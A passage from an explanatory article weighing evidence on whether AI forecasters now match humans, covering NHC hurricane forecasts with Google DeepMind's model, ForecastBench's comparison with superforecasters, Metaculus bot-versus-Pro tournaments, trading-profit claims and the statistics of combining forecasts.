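Such changes cause problems for officials who have to decide on an evacuation. If a model's predicted landfall jumps 100 miles east, a forecaster may move the official track only part of the way until later runs confirm the change. NHC knowingly accepts a larger error when the shift is real, because a more consistent forecast keeps people from acting on a false signal when the next run jumps back.

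Over 2023–2025, the official Atlantic forecast changed less from one cycle to the next than HCCA, the GFS or the European Centre's model at lead times of around four and five days. Local 10 reports that GDMI had much lower track errors than the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, but its predictions jumped erratically before settling on a shift to the east. The official forecast moved east more gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track faster than GDMI, and with more consistent timing.

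Forecasters also issue warnings, and track and intensity errors don't measure how good those are. NHC issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge to arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. A small track error that puts a town on the wrong side of the warning boundary can matter more than a larger error over open water.

Averages can also hide the most dangerous changes in intensity. NHC scores forecasts of rapid intensification with the critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number of cases in which rapid intensification was forecast, occurred or both. Missed events and false alarms lower the score equally, and cases in which rapid intensification was neither forecast nor occurred don't count. Over 2023–2025, the official forecast scored higher than the models in the comparison and correctly forecast more of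 the events. But NHC wasn't yet using GDMI when this period began, so the result doesn't settle how forecasters compare with GDMI.

A separate comparison of probability forecasts for 2025 found that Google DeepMind's ensemble was the best model at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but did poorly at shorter lead times. In September 2025, Google updated the software that tracks storms in the model's output, which may have affected these scores.

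### Hurricane Melissa

Forecasters used the model during Hurricane Melissa. While the storm was still weak, traditional models disagreed about whether it would stay weak and reach Haiti or strengthen and turn towards Jamaica. According to Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026), its model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead.

By then, NHC's forecasters had spent months checking the model's predictions against other storms. They used the model alongside physics-based hurricane models, satellite data and measurements from aircraft that fly into storms. NHC then forecast that Melissa would grow from Category 1 to Category 5, the first time it had predicted so large an increase. Jamaica's weather service received the forecast early enough for local officials to mobilise resources and organise evacuations. On 28 October, Melissa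 became the strongest hurricane on record to hit the island.

Most of this account comes from the model's developer, but NHC agrees that the AI models indicated Melissa's likely track and strength very early. Hogsett cautions that Melissa is only one example, and that traditional models did better on other storms. We can't judge from one landfall whether 80% was the right probability, and we don't know what NHC would have forecast without the model. Forecasters made the official forecast for Melissa using the AI model and other guidance, and decided how far to trust each.

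## ForecastBench: language models against superforecasters

Weather models predict quantities that instruments have recorded for decades. Forecasting tournaments also include questions about wars, elections and one-off political decisions, which may have few comparable cases to learn from. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can attempt these questions because they can read about almost any subject and answer with a probability.

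ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in 2024, scores LLMs and people on such questions. Its human baseline is a panel of superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 FRI published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The evidence for parity is weaker than the evidence on hurricane tracks, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newest AI systems answered.

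### Questions, panels and leaderboards

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasts are due. Earlier tests often used past events and relied on the LLM's training data ending before the outcome. That is risky, partly because a search tool can return articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has matched human forecasters, includes a claim based on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. The review treats that result as inconclusive.

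A new round starts every two weeks. Each has 500 questions, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling templates with data from conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period that winter than its average over the past year. Forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

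The other half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people forecast or bet on events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Examples include whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by a given date. On the main leaderboard, forecasters see the platform's probability, called the market price, which is usually ten days old by the deadline. The overall score is the plain average of the dataset score and the market score.

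Karger and colleagues recruited two human panels in the summer of 2024. The public panel had 500 people, who each answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey. The other panel had 39 superforecasters, who were given nine days and also started with 20 questions each. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer further questions. Each question received about 49 forecasts from the public and about eight from superforecasters. The human baselines are the medians of those forecasts.

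In this first comparison, everyone answered the same 200 questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the public 0.121 and the best LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Claude had access to the market prices, and the best LLM without them scored 0.136. Some of the market questions were still open, so Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on those by their distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast, which served as the provisional ground truth.

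FRI now publishes three leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests unmodified LLMs without tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search and combinations of models, and FRI waits 50 days before adding a system to it. The preliminary leaderboard gives earlier results, typically about ten days after a system enters, but it covers only dataset questions. FRI's overall parity finding comes from the tournament leaderboard.

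### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Because the 2024 panel shares no questions with the newest AI systems, FRI can't compare their raw Brier scores and adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the market scores from FRI's public code and data. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the calculations can be repeated. On the tournament leaderboard, the adjustment for market questions has four steps:

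1. Take the forecaster's squared error on each question.
2. Subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.
3. Average the differences over all the forecaster's questions.
4. Add the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions, which brings the result back to the usual Brier scale.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer one question, and these two questions make up the whole pool.

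| | Ana's question | Ben's question |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 60% | 90% |
| Forecast | 70% | 80% |
| Outcome | Happened | Happened |
| Forecaster's squared error | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Market's squared error | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Difference | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Adjusted score, after adding 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.115 |

Ben has the better raw score, but his question was easier. Ana has the better adjusted score because she did better than the market and Ben did worse. With one question each, this could easily be luck. The real scores average over many questions.

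Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' results. It uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. The estimates depend on forecasters who answered both old and new questions and so link the two sets, much as ColabFold linked one CASP round to the next.

For example, suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older LLM scores 0.14. Two years later, on a new set of questions, the older LLM scores 0.10 and a new system scores 0.07. The new system's raw score is better than the superforecasters', but the older LLM's improvement suggests that the new questions are easier. The older LLM is 0.04 behind the superforecasters and 0.03 behind the new system, so we would estimate that the new system is still 0.01 behind the superforecasters.

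This estimate assumes that the older LLM's ability stayed the same. An LLM's knowledge goes out of date, so FRI excludes models from the difficulty estimates if their training data ended more than a year ago. Linking 2024 to 2026 therefore requires several generations of models, and each step adds uncertainty.

The market adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. But Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a forecaster who happened to get many uncertain questions would gain from this. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would improve their score by only about 0.0006. Dominus also reports that in FRI's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

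### The Brier Index

In March 2026 FRI changed the scale on its leaderboards to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The square root converts the score back to units of probability, and subtracting it from 1 makes higher scores better. A perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who always answers 50% scores 50%. When FRI introduced the index, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%.

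These percentages aren't the share of questions that a forecaster got right. Someone who gives a 51% chance to every event that happens and a 49% chance to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51%.

FRI first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards overstating certainty. This incentive nearly disappears by ten independent questions, and FRI scores each system on hundreds. Converting Brier scores to the index also doesn't change the rankings, because FRI averages the scores before taking the square root.

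The index can still move when nobody's forecasts change. In April 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters scored 80.3% on market questions and the nearest AI system 75.8%. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6%, although their forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the constant added in the last step of the adjustment. The constant had risen by 37% as the pool of questions changed.

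The constant also affects ratios. Good Judgment converted the April figures back to Brier scores and found that the AI system's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's constant, the same performances relative to the market would give about 33%. The difference between two adjusted Brier scores doesn't depend on the constant, so it is a safer way to track the gap over time.

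### How the gap closed

| Date of report | Superforecasters' Brier score | Best AI system's Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, same questions | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| October 2025, adjusted | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| March 2026, adjusted | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |

The best AI system on ForecastBench in October 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Measured against a constant forecast of 50%, the superforecasters had a skill score of 0.68 and GPT-4.5 had 0.60. LLMs had clearly passed the public by then, and the public median had fallen from second on the leaderboard a year earlier to 22nd.

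FRI then opened the tournament to outside teams. In early 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported that two of these teams were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was xAI, which gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model access to search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. The other was Cassi, a company whose system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several LLMs.

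FRI also extended straight lines through the scores of the best models to estimate when they would match the superforecasters. Its October 2025 estimate was November 2026, and its March 2026 estimate was May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. These dates were never very precise, since changing the scale from the Brier score to the Brier Index had alone moved the estimate by two months.

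The parity finding came in July 2026, earlier than either central estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system then became the first to rank above them on market questions. FRI considers these in some ways the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. By 11 August, Cassi's index on market questions was 76.6%, compared with 75.6% for the superforecasters.

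On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The top three came from a company called Torchcast. Until shortly before, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had ranked above the superforecasters. This leaderboard includes only dataset questions, so it doesn't measure performance on market questions.

### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal"

Overall, FRI found that several systems on the tournament leaderboard are "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters. For each system, FRI calculated a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least as large as the one observed if they and the system were equally accurate.

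| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Researchers usually reject the assumption of equality only if the p-value is below 0.05, and none of these is. A p-value of 0.41 means that a human lead of this size would be unsurprising if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good. It doesn't mean that there is a 41% chance that they are equally good.

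A test can also fail to find a difference because it has too little data. If FRI had scored only five questions in 2024, it would probably have found no significant difference between the superforecasters and the public. To show that an AI system is about equal to the superforecasters, FRI would have to choose a gap too small to matter, say 0.005 Brier points, and show that the true gap is very likely smaller.

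According to Dominus, the superforecasters' market score comes from only the 57 questions that have resolved, yet it counts as much as their score on 521 dataset questions. The market score's 95% interval is 0.034 Brier points wide, so a gap of 0.020 between superforecasters and language models, like the overall gap in October 2025, could easily go undetected on market questions alone.

FRI acknowledges that many of the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, makes the stronger claim that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on tests such as ForecastBench. Cassi's result supports rough parity as a best guess, but a small lead in either direction remains plausible. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems somewhat favor a human lead.

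### A human panel from 2024

In July 2026 Good Judgment replied to FRI with *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead, but many of its objections rest on details FRI itself published. It mainly objects that FRI keeps comparing new AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. FRI agrees that this comparison becomes less reliable with time.

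AI developers have had two years since the superforecaster panel to study the templates for the dataset questions and tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters answered those questions without preparation. The panel also made its forecasts only once, while superforecasters normally update theirs as news arrives. Good Judgment typically assigns at least 16 people to a question, twice the panel's average, and gives them a structured process for challenging and combining their forecasts.

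Good Judgment also claims that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", but this is true only of roughly the first half of the nine days. After that, they could read one another's reasoning and discuss the questions. The panel's forecasts were probably still worse than superforecasters can produce under good conditions, though nobody has measured by how much.

The baseline has also favoured the humans in one respect. A reader of FRI's October 2025 post, also published on the Effective Altruism Forum as *How well can large language models predict the future*, pointed out that FRI was comparing one LLM with a group's median, which is usually harder to beat than a single forecaster. This objection applies less to the leading entries of 2026, because xAI averages several forecasts and Cassi combines several models.

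FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but its results don't appear to be out as of early December. If people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, FRI won't need to estimate the gap through older models. Good Judgment fears that another one-off panel would eventually go out of date too, and proposes a continuing competition in which people can update their forecasts.

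### Many entries and one human score

With enough entries, one will beat the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment recounts in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that some superforecasters raised this point in an FRI survey. If each of 20 systems had an independent 5% chance of beating them by luck, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dominus counted 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test.

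In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three had fallen back below them as more questions resolved. To guard against such reversals, FRI waits 50 days before ranking a system on the tournament leaderboard. It also checked how stable its rankings are and considers the early results robust, although on market questions only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there.

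Seventeen entries score above the superforecasters, so the result can't be explained by a single lucky entry. But the entries aren't independent confirmations, because FRI compares all of them with the same human score. If the panel was unlucky with its questions, or if the difficulty adjustment is slightly off, every AI system benefits. Several entries also come from the same team and probably make similar errors.

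### Questions that reward looking things up

Many dataset questions require little more than finding a number and working out how often it has changed by a given amount in the past. LLMs can do this quickly for hundreds of questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a competing AI system, questions the relevance of items such as professional chess players' ratings. Good Judgment notes that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city.

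FRI accepts that LLMs may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is partly why it considers market questions so important. But Good Judgment argues that some market questions are of the same kind. FRI's own examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that about half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

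The questions that have resolved so far also tend to be short-term. Cassi's market entry is labelled 10 May 2026. If it made its first forecasts then, the questions in its August score all resolved within about three months, while the superforecasters' questions had two years to resolve.

Looking up data is a legitimate forecasting skill, since research is a large part of forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long, and that an LLM can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. The author works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen. The mix of questions still limits how far the result extends, because ForecastBench has only tested yes-or-no questions. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, FRI tried LLMs on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash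 would be if a particular party won the next election, and they did significantly worse. FRI planned to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026 and add questions that ask for a range of values.

### Repeating the market price

An LLM can get a decent score on market questions by copying the price in its prompt, as FRI itself discovered in 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly and half were within 0.5 percentage points of it.

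Basic LLMs do much better on market questions when they are given the market price. Dominus compared FRI's own test runs with and without it. The typical run had an index of 51.5% without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9%, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

Cassi's system also uses the market price. If its forecast differs significantly from the market's, an LLM reviews the forecast and may change it. According to Bastani and colleagues, this improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of its gap to the superforecasters at the time. The superforecasters had the market prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

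Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had investigated whether the leading systems do more than repeat the market. Dominus's analysis in August partly answers this. Cassi's 76.6% and the superforecasters' 75.6% are both above the 70.9% for copying the price shown and the 72.3% for copying a fresh price on the day forecasts were due. Copying alone therefore doesn't explain either score, although we can't tell how much Cassi's forecasts rely on the price.

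The advantage over the market is less certain than it looks from those figures. Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to use the uncorrected p-values for these two because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's point of comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled it out for leading the same leaderboard on largely the same data.

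Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions as further evidence that AI depends on the market. It says the AI system relied heavily on market-based trackers and matched the market without beating it. It adds that its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that LLMs haven't equalled them in its client work, though it calls that sample small. It also cites professional forecasters' large leads over bots on Metaculus, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this lead has since shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question.

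## Metaculus tournaments between professional forecasters and bots

ForecastBench has to compare new AI systems with people who answered different questions in 2024. In FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform and their clear explanations, compete against bots, which are programs that research a question, consult one or more LLMs and submit a forecast automatically. The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. They also finished ahead in the spring and summer of 2026, but by margins small enough to be due to luck.

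### Same questions, same weeks

Wilson (2026) analysed the spring 2026 season for Metaculus in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The season ran from 7 January to 15 April and had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Metaculus drew about a third of the questions at random for the Pros, which left 99 for comparing them with the bots: 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice.

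The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days, though this let them use the latest news. They couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them.

Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Picking the top ten on the 99 shared questions would have been unfair to the Pros, because some of 173 entrants will always do well by luck. The Pros had similarly qualified through their past results. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numeric questions.

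### What a point means

FutureEval's scores use the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = 100 × ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Certainty in the right answer scores 0, and everything else scores below 0. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper. To compare two teams, Metaculus subtracts one team's score from the other's, which is the same as taking the logarithm of a ratio:

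Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bot team gives an event an 80% chance and the Pro team gives it 70%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bot team's logarithmic score | −22.3 | −160.9 |
| Pro team's logarithmic score | −35.7 | −120.4 |
| Head-to-head score | +13.4 | −40.5 |

The bots can expect to gain 2.6 points on such a question if the true chance is 80%, and to lose 2.8 if it is 70%. The expected difference is small, even though the teams disagree by ten percentage points and one of them is exactly right. The score on any single question is much larger and depends on how the event turns out.

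The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the Pros give it 10% and it happens, the bots lose about 230 points. If it doesn't happen, the bots gain about 9.5 points, so they need about 24 such gains to offset one loss.

When more than two forecasters compete, Metaculus uses the peer score, which is a forecaster's average head-to-head score against everyone else. The peer scores on a question add up to zero.

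A head-to-head score of zero means only that the two sides did equally well. If an event happens, the score is zero whether both teams gave it 60% or 95%, although their logarithmic scores would be −51 in the first case and −5 in the second. The score therefore measures the bots relative to the Pros, even though real events decide it. Unlike a win rate, it keeps measuring improvement if the bots pull ahead, but its maximum depends on how far the Pros fall short of a perfect score. If the Pros' logarithmic score averaged −40, a bot team that was always certain and always right would score +40.

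### Results by season

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season, and the last column converts it into a ratio of probabilities. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, the bots typically assigned the actual outcome a probability 82% as high as the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
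| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 99.7% |

On 1 December, Wilson reported a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for summer 2026, and the summer interval in the table is calculated from that value. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. The difference between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

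The score improved by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which is about four times the standard error of the difference and much too large to be chance. Metaculus has no team result for the months in between, so we can't tell whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

The lack of progress before that is harder to explain, because LLMs were improving quickly. Metaculus suggested two reasons in its analysis of the second quarter of 2025. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and bots did worse on the numeric and multiple-choice questions Metaculus added in 2025. The Pros had probably also improved. They had better AI tools for research by then, although those Metaculus asked thought learning to work as a team had helped more.

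The bots were improving too. A simple bot that Metaculus ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, placed 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Metaculus made only small changes to it, so it probably fell mostly because the competition got stronger. FutureEval's human baseline moves because the Pros have also been improving, whereas ForecastBench uses a panel from 2024. If the Pros keep improving, a bot team has to improve to keep the same score.

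By spring 2026 the leading bots used newer models and did more research. Metaculus's own bots run an internet search, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, and combine five forecasts. One of these bots placed second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best of them placed 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, uses several research services in parallel and combines forecasts from multiple runs, according to its maker. In a survey of bot makers, nine of the ten highest-placed respondents from outside Metaculus reported using OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

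In spring, the bot team led only on numeric questions, by 3.5 points. It trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on the nine multiple-choice ones. These samples are too small to support strong conclusions. Numeric questions also gave bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. A bot submits its distribution through software and can put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person has to shape a curve on a screen. This inflates the bot's score when the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

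### Individual Pros still lead

In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros beat every individual bot. Nine of the ten did so in spring 2026, and four did in summer 2026, when Pros took six of the top ten places.

Pooling probably helped the bots more than the Pros, which would explain how the two teams nearly tied in a season when nine Pros beat every bot. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The bots worked separately and used different methods, so some of their errors cancelled out. The Pros had already seen one another's forecasts, so there was less to gain from taking their median. However, adding weak bots makes a team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

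The individual ranking also depends on how many questions each bot answered, because Metaculus ranks by total points. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen, averaged 23.2 points in spring, a higher average than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. Its average is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 11 to 35, but part of the Pros' lead over individual bots came from answering more questions.

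### How many questions it would take

Spring's interval implies that the head-to-head score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If summer also had about 100 shared questions, its p-value implies a standard deviation of about 32. We can use these figures to estimate how large a tournament must be to detect a true difference between the teams:

Questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ true difference)²

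The factor 7.85 gives the tournament an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

| True difference (points per question) | Questions needed, standard deviation 18 | Questions needed, standard deviation 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 320 |
| 2 | 640 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| 0.26 | 38,000 | 119,000 |

Halving the difference in scores between the bots and the Pros quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. The Pros' 20-point lead in 2025 was easy to confirm with 93 questions. Confirming a one-point lead for either side would take at least 2,500. At roughly 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than eight years, and both the bots and the Pros would have changed by then.

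A tournament can fail to detect a difference that matters. In the example above, a bot team that said 80% when the true chance was 70% could expect to lose 2.8 points. If the bots made an error of that size on every question and the Pros made none, a season of 99 questions would usually be too short to detect the difference.

Even these estimates may be optimistic. They assume that the questions are independent and that extreme scores don't distort the average much, but one confident mistake can largely determine a season's result. The 230-point loss described earlier would move an average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, more than the whole gap in spring.

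Combining the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bots a score of about −1.0, with a 95% interval of roughly −4.1 to 2.1. The Pros could still be meaningfully better, and the bots could have a small lead but are unlikely to have a large one. Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models could surpass the Pro Forecasters by mid-2027, based on a separate leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt. The team results would probably take years to confirm a bot lead of a point or two, but one season should be enough to confirm a lead of ten.

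### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest that people and bots enter as individuals. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI system won it for the first time in summer 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, in a field of hundreds.

The Cup and the team comparison can give different results because they measure different things. Metaculus invites "forecasters new and experienced" to enter the Cup, while FutureEval uses a team of ten people chosen for their record. The Cup also ranks people individually, so they don't benefit from pooling their forecasts, whereas a bot can combine several models and still count as one entrant.

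Points in the Cup grow with the number of questions answered. Someone who averages 20 points on 20 questions finishes with 400, while someone who averages 12 on 50 questions finishes with 600. This makes a large difference to how Metaculus's own bots compare with people. In the spring 2026 Cup, the best-placed of these bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. So everyone ahead of it was in that group, and it placed in the group's bottom half. The same was true in the previous two Cups.

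Frequent updating also earns points, because the ordinary peer score averages a forecaster's performance over the whole time a question is open. Suppose a question stays open for 20 days, and news on the tenth day raises the right forecast from 50% to 90%. If the event happens, a bot that updates at once outscores a person who updates five days later by 100 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 59 points, on each of those five days. Averaged over all 20 days, the bot's lead is about 15 points, even if the two forecasts match on every other day. A bot can easily recheck every question daily, while most people don't have the time. FutureEval removes this advantage by scoring only the forecasts that stand when a question closes.

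Updating forecasts promptly and answering every question are useful to anyone who needs a current forecast, but a bot can do both without judging a question better than an expert who has studied it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) says the Cup also has only about fifty questions. In spring, the difference between the two teams' scores had a standard deviation of 18 points per question. If the scores of two equally good forecasters differed as much, luck alone would typically separate their totals by about 127 points (18 × √50). Individuals probably differ more than teams do, although averaging over time may reduce the spread. On 20 August, the first-place bot had 661 points and the fifth-place bot had 533, a difference of 128, according to standings that Telling the Future published. People held second and third that day, and one of the bots overtook both before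 the end.

Placings also change from one Cup to the next. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third, but Preseen didn't make the top five in summer. After the spring result, Astral Codex Ten called the contest between humans and AIs a "statistical dead heat". It also cited the Cup in November when it claimed that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans. The FutureEval results are consistent with "equal", but the bot team hasn't yet finished ahead of the Pros in any season.

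### Trading profits as evidence

Some AI forecasting firms also cite the money they make on prediction markets as evidence. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a US prediction market, by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. It also reports that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Companies that sell forecasts benefit from these claims, and we should treat the figures as self-reported.

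Even if the figures are exact, they are weaker evidence of accuracy than a tournament score. Turning $35 into $1.94 million means multiplying it by about 55,000. If 55,000 people each started with $35 and kept staking everything on fair bets until they lost it all or reached that sum, we'd expect about one to succeed. The developer may have been skilled, but newspapers rarely report on traders who tried something similar and lost their money, so one success is hard to interpret. The FutureSearch return is more modest and easier to believe, but it covers only about three months, and a few large bets could account for it.

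Profit also depends on how much a trader stakes, so two systems with identical forecasts can earn very different returns. Stair AI (2026), which sells software for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches on the prediction market Polymarket. It reports that 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. In 24% of bets, the agent went against the outcome its own reasoning most supported. These figures, too, are self-reported.

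Beating a market price would be an achievement, since the price reflects what many traders know. To compare its results with the Pros', a firm would have to publish all its forecasts before the outcomes were known, including those it didn't bet on, and have the Pros answer the same questions.

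## What people still add when the model scores better

Google DeepMind's GDMI predicted hurricane tracks more accurately on average than the official forecast in 2025, but the forecasters may still have known something the model lacked. If the model and the forecasters make errors in different kinds of storms, a forecast that draws on both can be more accurate than either. Researchers can test this by combining the two forecasts and checking whether the error falls.

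### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a model's errors have a variance of 1.00 and a person's have a variance of 1.44. If neither has a constant bias, these variances are also their mean squared errors, and the person's typical error is 1.2 times the model's. How much it helps to combine their predictions depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if the errors rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

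With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance of the errors is 0.5 × 1.0 × 1.2 = 0.60, and the best weight on the model is:

(1.44 − 0.60) ÷ (1.00 + 1.44 − 2 × 0.60) = 0.68

The person's forecast gets the remaining 0.32 of the weight. The mix has an error variance of 0.87, 13% below the model's, even though the person is clearly the worse forecaster.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Error variance, best mix | Error variance, plain average |
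|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The human forecast adds nothing when the correlation between its errors and the model's is 0.83. This threshold is the model's typical error divided by the person's (1.0 ÷ 1.2). The last column shows that a plain average can do worse than the model alone even when the human forecast adds useful information.

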